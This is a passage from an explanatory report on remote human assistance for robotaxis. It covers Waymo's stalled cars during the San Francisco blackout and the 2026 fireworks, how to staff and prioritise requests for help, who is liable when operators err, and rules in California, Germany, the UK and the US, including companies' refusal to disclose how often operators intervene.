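| About 3 pm | Waymo began to recall some cars because its own facilities had lost power. City dispatchers began calling its hotline for emergency services. |
| About 5 pm | Cars' requests to confirm that they could cross dark junctions rose far above normal. |
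| 5:14 pm | An ambulance set out and met a stopped Waymo car, which delayed it by 40 minutes. |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for another fire, and a Waymo car blocked one of their units. A dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo at 5:53. |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspended its service. |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city received more reports of trouble with driverless cars than at any other time that day. |

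Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog that left some cars stopped at junctions. There were about 1,600 stops. Some news reports gave this as the number of frozen cars, but some cars stopped more than once.

Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble in the early hours. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's head of emergency management, told a hearing in March that problems began "almost immediately". Both may be right about what they saw, because a few blocked fire crews can matter a great deal to a city without showing up in a company's fleet statistics.

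SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter involved several cars. One city transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency believes these figures are too low because its staff were too busy to record everything.

The surge also overwhelmed the hotline for getting the cars moved. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold, including 53 minutes on one call. They were also taking about 40 per cent more emergency calls than on an average day.

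Waymo told the hearing that it hadn't paused service immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that the power company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. In Fortune (2025), Koopman calls the episode an "operational management failure" and argues that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have problems.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it was starting out. They had worked during smaller outages, but the fleet had since grown. The company updated its cars' software to account for power cuts and set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals.

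### Too few operators or a lost connection

The number of dark signals doesn't explain the backlog by itself. If each of the 7,000 crossings had required one 30-second answer, 70 agents could have given all the answers in 50 minutes, and the crossings were spread over many hours. Demand was therefore far lower than in the invented example, yet a queue formed. Perhaps answers took much longer than 30 seconds on dark, jammed streets, cars asked several times at the same junction, or few agents were on duty or certified to answer the question.

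Soon after the event, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested three other possibilities in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, labelling them as speculation. The cars may have lost their wireless connection, they may have rejected the advice they received, or Waymo may have managed its queue badly. Bad management can make delays lead to further delays. For example, if an answer arrives after the traffic has changed, the car may have to send another request, which makes the queue longer for every other car.

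At first, many people blamed the lost connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut had also knocked out cellular networks. Two days after the outage, a Waymo spokesperson partly confirmed this explanation in a statement that LightSource reproduces, blaming some delays on the outage's scale and its "impact on local connectivity". Waymo's later blog post and its filing mention the backlog but not the connection.

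Most cars were probably still connected, because Waymo received far more requests than usual, and a car with no connection can't send one. But a weak connection could have added to the backlog, since an agent can't help another car while waiting 20 seconds for a picture to load.

More agents won't help a car that can't reach them. Such a car needs a second network or must be able to get out of the way by itself. Regulators could distinguish network failures from a shortage of agents by asking when each request left the car, when it reached Waymo, when an agent opened it and when the answer arrived. Waymo hasn't published these times. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company at first declined to give the number of stopped cars publicly, calling it a trade secret. Waymo released the number three weeks later.

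### The fireworks of 4 July 2026

More than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks on 4 July 2026. According to the New York Times article in The Star, Waymo had prepared by sending an employee to the city's emergency operations centre and agreeing to limit where passengers could order cars. It also had a team that could take manual control of stuck vehicles.

Even so, reports of stalled Waymo cars began more than two hours before the show. Several cars ran out of battery in the traffic, and tow trucks couldn't reach them for two hours. KQED (2026) reports that more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours. Some drivers waited behind Waymo cars for more than three hours. A Waymo spokeswoman said several factors had caused the disruption and that the company's cars had "contributed to congestion".

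These accounts describe a shortage of people and trucks on the spot. None mentions a backlog of requests for remote help or a lost connection, so there is no good reason to blame a shortage of remote agents. A remote agent can tell a car how to get around an obstacle but can't recharge its battery. Cars that someone has to fetch therefore wait in a second queue, which moves much more slowly than the queue for remote help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's own crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars during the blackout.

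The software changes made after the blackout were of little use here because they dealt with dark traffic lights. Four months later, a storm caused a different problem. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several Waymo cars caused traffic jams when they couldn't get through flooded streets, and that the company paused its San Francisco service again. The hotline had also had problems before the blackout. In June 2025, dispatchers made five calls lasting 38 minutes in total without getting an effective response, according to SFMTA, and Waymo addressed the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

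### Why requests come together

A company that staffs for average demand relies on its machines needing help at different times. That is reasonable when the causes are local, such as a fallen branch or a badly parked van. But machines often leave their designed envelope for a shared reason. A power cut, flood or festival affects every car in the area. Cars that run the same software also tend to need help in the same situations, so if one needs help at a dark signal, the next probably will too. A stopped car may also block the car behind it, which then needs help as well.

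This risk barely shows in the average request rate. Suppose blackouts like the one in the worked example take up one hour in every 2,000. Even if the fleet kept up its initial rate of 14,000 requests an hour throughout each blackout, its long-run average would rise only from 3,000 an hour to about 3,006. A manager who looked only at the average would see no reason to hire more people.

In its reply to Markey, Waymo said it tracks requests by city and time of day and uses projected trips and mileage to make sure it has enough staff. At the March hearing, its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said it could also add agents as demand rose. Such forecasts should work well for a busy Friday night, but less well for an event with no precedent in the records, which is the kind of event a human fallback is meant to handle.

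The same event can also reduce the help available. In July the traffic that trapped the cars also kept the tow trucks away, and in December Waymo's own facilities had power cuts too. Ghallab and colleagues' argument requires a person who can take over outside the envelope, which for a fleet means enough people to take over from all the machines that one event may push outside it.

### What companies can do

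The easiest remedy is to send fewer requests. If the 1,000 cars in the worked example each sent a request every ten minutes of driving instead of every five, the average wait for an agent would fall from nearly four minutes to about two seconds. Waymo's system for marking areas without power reduces requests because one decision about a district can replace hundreds of separate answers.

The drawback of having cars ask for help less often is that they make more decisions on their own. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, where treating the dark lights as a four-way stop would have been wrong. This remedy also works only for events that designers have anticipated or already experienced.

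Reserve staff can help with any event, but they are expensive. The 14,000 requests an hour would keep 117 agents busy without a break, so the company would need perhaps 125 on duty, compared with an ordinary load of 25. It could keep some of them on call, but they would have to start within minutes. In San Francisco, service was suspended less than an hour after requests rose. Waymo says it has improved its staffing for major incidents, but at the hearing it couldn't say how many people it had added.

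Companies can also withdraw vehicles before the queue gets long. In its reply to Markey, Zoox says it monitors in real time how busy its tacticians are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more tacticians or transfers work to another centre. In the worked example, parking 500 of the 1,000 cars would bring the average wait down to about one second. The number of cars driving at any moment would fall only from about 540 to about 450, because so many of the original 1,000 were stopped in the road.

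Withdrawal has to begin early, because a car must drive somewhere to park and may cross several dark junctions on the way. The city's reports peaked after Waymo had suspended its service, which supports Koopman's view that Waymo acted too late. If the company acts early, it will sometimes cancel rides over a surge that would have passed by itself, perhaps when people badly need to get home. It can reduce this disruption by letting passengers finish their trips and refusing only new ones.

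Once cars have jammed, the order in which agents answer them matters. Smith noticed in images of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. He suggests that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which he thinks may be difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

Suppose five cars stand in a line and each needs permission to cross a junction. If an agent starts at the front, five answers clear the line. If the agent starts at the back, the first four answers go to cars that can't move, and those cars may have to ask again once the front car has left. In the worst case, the remaining cars all ask again each time a car leaves, the agent starts at the back again, and the line needs 15 answers. Software that knows where the cars are could put the front car first, or let one agent handle the whole line.

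Software could also prioritize a car blocking an ambulance over one waiting in a quiet side street. Waymo told the March hearing that it had created a kind of triage system for operational problems, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Like early withdrawal, triage can work even if nobody foresaw the cause of the jam, but the company has to know which cars are blocking the way. In December, the dispatchers who could have identified those cars for the company were waiting on hold.

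## Who answers for the decision and what the rules require

Suppose the delivery vehicle finally gets an operator's attention, pulls out around the fallen branch and hits a cyclist coming the other way. What the operator did partly determines who has to pay for the cyclist's injuries and who, if anyone, broke the law.

In one variant, the vehicle's sensors can't detect what is past a bend, so it sends the operator the question "Is the oncoming lane clear?" The operator looks at the picture for four seconds, misses the cyclist, who appears as a few dark pixels against a hedge, and answers "Yes". The vehicle then plans its own path, steers and accelerates. In the other variant, the operator takes remote control, sees the cyclist late because the video lags, and turns the wheel too far.

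When the operator gives a wrong answer, at least four parties contribute to the collision. The designers let the vehicle act on a one-word answer about a lane it couldn't see. The company chose the cameras, the training and how long operators spend on each request. The vehicle followed the answer and didn't brake in time. The operator misread the picture. If any one of them had done better, the cyclist might be unhurt, so the designers, the company and the operator can each truthfully say that the others contributed. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands.

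The designers and the company may share the blame even when a remote operator is steering, because the designers chose to let a person drive by delayed video and the company chose the network. Blame seems easier to place in this case because the operator directly controls the machine.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how people often settle such cases by blaming someone who had little control over the system. She called that person a moral crumple zone because they absorb the blame and protect the system's reputation and its makers, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside.

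Elish argues that automation takes control away from people faster than ideas about responsibility change. The public and the courts assume that whoever still holds a title such as pilot or operator also still has control. After an accident, they look for the nearest person, whose job was to handle whatever the automation could not.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Operators thought the light meant the valve was closed and made the accident worse, and early accounts blamed them heavily. Another example is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots stalled the plane, but automation had given them little practice in flying by hand at cruising altitude.

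In a later case, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Its software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking and cut the staff in each car from two to one. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

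But Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. A person with limited control over a system can still be at fault for not using that control.

A person can also deserve blame without steering anything. In 2016 a railway dispatcher near Bad Aibling in Germany, distracted by a game on his phone, let two trains onto the same stretch of single track. Twelve people died, and a court sent him to prison. He had the training, the information and the time to decide correctly. An operator who answers "Yes" without looking at the picture is in a similar position, but one who looks carefully at a bad picture is not.

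The argument for holding the company accountable is that it has the most control. It chooses the design and the staffing, earns the fares, can buy insurance and keeps the records that would show what went wrong. In many legal systems, an employer must already pay for harm that its employees negligently cause at work, so the cyclist wouldn't have to prove which employee made the mistake. Outsourcing can complicate this because a company is not always liable for its contractor's staff. Waymo, for example, said in its reply to Markey that vendors oversee its agents in the Philippines, under Waymo's supervision.

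The two arguments are compatible if compensation and punishment are separate questions. The company should compensate the cyclist in both variants because it built the arrangement that failed. The operator should face personal penalties only for failures within their control, such as looking at a phone. But a company that pays the victim can still make an operator its crumple zone. Waymo's policy of immediate decertification, for example, risks this.

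### When an operator becomes a driver

The first legal question is often whether anyone was driving. SAE J3016 defines remote driving as a remote person performing part or all of the driving task in real time, including steering, braking and accelerating. The person who does this is a driver, while a remote assistant, who only gives information or advice, is not.

J3016 defines terms and doesn't itself impose duties, but companies and legislators build on it. In 2023, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published a best practice for remote assistance. Under it, a remote assistant can't perform safety-critical functions such as driving. Aurora "led the charge" to create its definitions, according to Interiano.

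In Texas, who answers for a traffic violation can depend on whether a person is steering the vehicle remotely. When an automated driving system is engaged, state law treats the system's owner as the operator under traffic law. Waymo, not its agent, was therefore answerable for the violation that followed the agent's wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. If a person steers remotely, the automated system is no longer driving. Texas generally defines an operator as someone who drives or physically controls a vehicle, which seems to include the remote driver.

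Tesla's direct control is remote driving under J3016, which has no exception for low speeds. The people who do it are therefore remote drivers, although Tesla calls them "remote assistance operators". Under the same definition, the crashes under remote control in Austin and Houston were drivers' mistakes, even at 2 mph.

Under J3016, suggesting a path counts as assistance rather than driving, because the vehicle still does the driving. The standard gives a nearly identical example in which a vehicle can't get past roadworks, a remote person supplies a new path, and the vehicle follows it. It would still be assistance if the path led the delivery vehicle into the cyclist.

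The definition depends on who moves the controls, even though someone else may have made the decision. A company can therefore reduce its operators' legal duties by having them draw a path for the vehicle instead of steering it, even if the vehicle can't check the path itself.

The UK uses a different test. Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. The vehicle is still autonomous if an agent waits for requests, but not if someone watches the video throughout, ready to press a stop button, even if they never press it.

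### Rules in California, Germany and the UK

California regulates how emergency officials reach the companies behind driverless cars. Since July 2026, a 2024 statute has required manufacturers to keep a dedicated telephone line for these officials and to fit each car with a voice link to a remote person. When officials declare a "do not enter" zone, the manufacturer has two minutes to redirect its cars. The DMV's 2026 regulations also require companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. This limit would have helped the dispatchers who waited on hold during the San Francisco blackout, but it doesn't apply to requests from the cars themselves, which wait in a separate queue.

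When a driverless car breaks a traffic law in California, police can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, whereas before they had nobody to ticket.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a technical supervisor, a natural person who can remotely switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously, because the vehicle must put itself into a minimal risk condition if it can't go on. The role is close to remote assistance, but its duties are set by statute. A separate ordinance has allowed remote driving in approved areas since December 2025, for a five-year trial period, and treats the person at the control station as the driver.

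The UK's Act requires a vehicle with nobody in charge on board to have a licensed operator, a company that oversees its journeys and responds to problems. Another company, the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The government plans to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027, and until then it can issue permits for pilot passenger services.

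| Rules | Who must be reachable | How fast | Licence | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | A person on the emergency line and the car's voice link | 30 seconds for emergency officials' calls | For driverless tests, a licence for that class of vehicle | Manufacturer receives traffic notices; ordinary injury law covers harm |
| Germany, autonomous vehicles | Technical supervisor | Without undue delay | Driving licence and, under the 2022 rules, a technical qualification | Vehicle's keeper, even without fault; the keeper must also insure the supervisor |
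| Germany, remote driving | Remote driver | Continuous control | Driving licence | Keeper, even without fault, and the driver if at fault |
| UK | Licensed operator company | No figure in the Act | Left to regulations | Insurer pays the victim first and can then recover from whoever was at fault |
| US federal | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule | Mostly state law |

In 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales proposed to the government a way to avoid creating crumple zones in remote driving. Remote drivers should answer for their driving as other drivers do, it recommended, but the company should answer for problems beyond the driver's control, such as a lost connection. Under this rule, the operator in the second variant would be responsible for turning the wheel too far, unless the video had frozen.

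NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports that countries including the United States, China and Japan voted on 24 June 2026 for a United Nations regulation on automated driving. The draft required manufacturers to run a safety management system, submit a safety case (a documented argument that the vehicle is safe) and monitor vehicles after release. American companies won't have to follow the regulation unless NHTSA writes it into US rules.

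### What seven companies wouldn't disclose

Senator Edward J. Markey's office found in March 2026 that no federal standards governed remote assistance. All seven companies Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their operators intervene, but they gave different reasons.

Waymo argued in its reply that the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding how well its cars perform, because the cars resolve most requests themselves. It also said that the figures are trade secrets that would show competitors at home and abroad how its engineering is progressing, and that releasing internal details could endanger national security. May Mobility objected that companies have no standard way of counting, so the figures could mislead. Nuro cited security, privacy and confidentiality, Tesla cited trade secrets, and Aurora offered a private briefing.

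Markey also asked for every crash or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional replied that it had none. Waymo declined to say on 17 February, five weeks after its agent gave a wrong answer in Austin. The public learned of that mistake from the NTSB in March. Tesla's published reply of 26 March does not answer the question, although two of its cars had crashed under remote control by then. The secrecy about how often operators help therefore extended to known failures.

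Waymo was the only company with operators abroad. Its agents in the Philippines need a Philippine driving licence, a clean record and upper-intermediate English, and they train on local American road rules. Markey's office objects that a foreign licence is no substitute for a US one, because road rules differ between countries. Road rules also differ between US states, and the agent who misled the car in Texas worked in Michigan, so training in the rules of the city where the car drives seems more useful than any one licence. A stronger objection to using operators abroad is that an American court can question a witness in Michigan much more easily than one in the Philippines.

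Waymo's main evidence of outside review is the 2025 TÜV SÜD audit. The auditors spent several days at a remote assistance site, examined training and daily work, and compared Waymo's practices with the 2023 best practice. No other company reported as much. But the industry wrote the best practice, and an audit of procedures can't replace a published count of wrong answers.

### Why the rates matter

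It is hard to judge one wrong answer in Austin without knowing how many answers agents gave. As an invented example, suppose it was the only serious error in a year when Waymo's cars drove four million miles a week. If an agent's answer decided what a car did once every 1,000 miles, agents made about 208,000 such decisions that year, compared with about 2,080 if it happened once every 100,000 miles. The error rate would be 100 times as high in the second case, but the public record would look the same.

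Without these figures, outsiders also can't tell how much of a fleet's good safety record depends on people. That matters when the fleet grows faster than its staff, or when a power cut leaves cars waiting for agents to respond. Outsiders can't check Waymo's statement that its cars need materially less help per mile than they used to, or judge whether the company has enough agents.

The companies are right that one raw number could mislead. A cautious car that sends a request for confirmation at every dark traffic light would look worse than a reckless one that never sends any. California's reports of "disengagements", in which test drivers took over from the software, could also mislead because companies counted them differently. The remedy is to define several numbers and publish them together: requests per mile, requests for which the car waited, answers that changed what the car did,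 and answers that a later check found to be wrong.

Trade secrecy is a better reason for withholding figures from the public than from a regulator. NHTSA has a procedure for receiving confidential business information, and Waymo objected partly because Markey might publish its letter without legal protection. NHTSA could collect the figures in confidence and publish totals for the industry. That would show whether remote help is common, though passengers couldn't compare companies.

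### What has followed in Washington

Senator Edward J. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate. He also announced that he would introduce a bill with reporting requirements and standards for signal delay and operators' location and qualifications (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

NHTSA is replacing its 2017 guidance on automated driving. NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* says the agency will release draft chapters one by one and take comments for a year. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, lists remote assistance among the topics. In NACTO's *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026), city transport officials ask for the remote assistance chapter to set out what NHTSA expects of companies, though such guidance is voluntary.

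Binding rules will take longer. *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving systems in March 2026, and that its head, Jonathan Morrison, hopes to finish them before President Trump's term ends. Morrison also said that emergency crews don't bring extra people to drive robotaxis out of the way. NHTSA can already impose conditions on vehicles that need an exemption from its safety standards. Zoox's exemption, for example, expressly permits remote guidance and requires training and reporting.

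NHTSA's existing reporting order covers crashes. It produced 517 reports involving automated driving systems from June to December 2025, but it would not capture a remote operator's wrong answer that led a car past a school bus without hitting anyone. The AV Safety Data Act, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced in January, would add reporting of miles travelled and unplanned stoppages. That would reveal incidents like those during the San Francisco blackout, but not how often operators intervene.

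The most detailed federal proposal on remote staff is the BUILD America 250 Act, which covers commercial vehicles such as trucks (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). A House committee approved it 62 to 2 in May. The Act would require remote drivers to work in the United States and hold the right licence, and would count time spent monitoring a truck as driving time. A new committee could recommend how many trucks one person may be responsible for.

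The bill takes key definitions from J3016. It covers "remote assistants performing covered aspects of the dynamic driving task", but under J3016's definition, a remote assistant performs no part of that task. Regulators would have to decide whether the phrase covers people who only give advice. If it does, the bill could be expensive for Aurora, whose remote staff work 12-hour shifts, because federal rules limit truck drivers to 11 hours of driving before they must rest.
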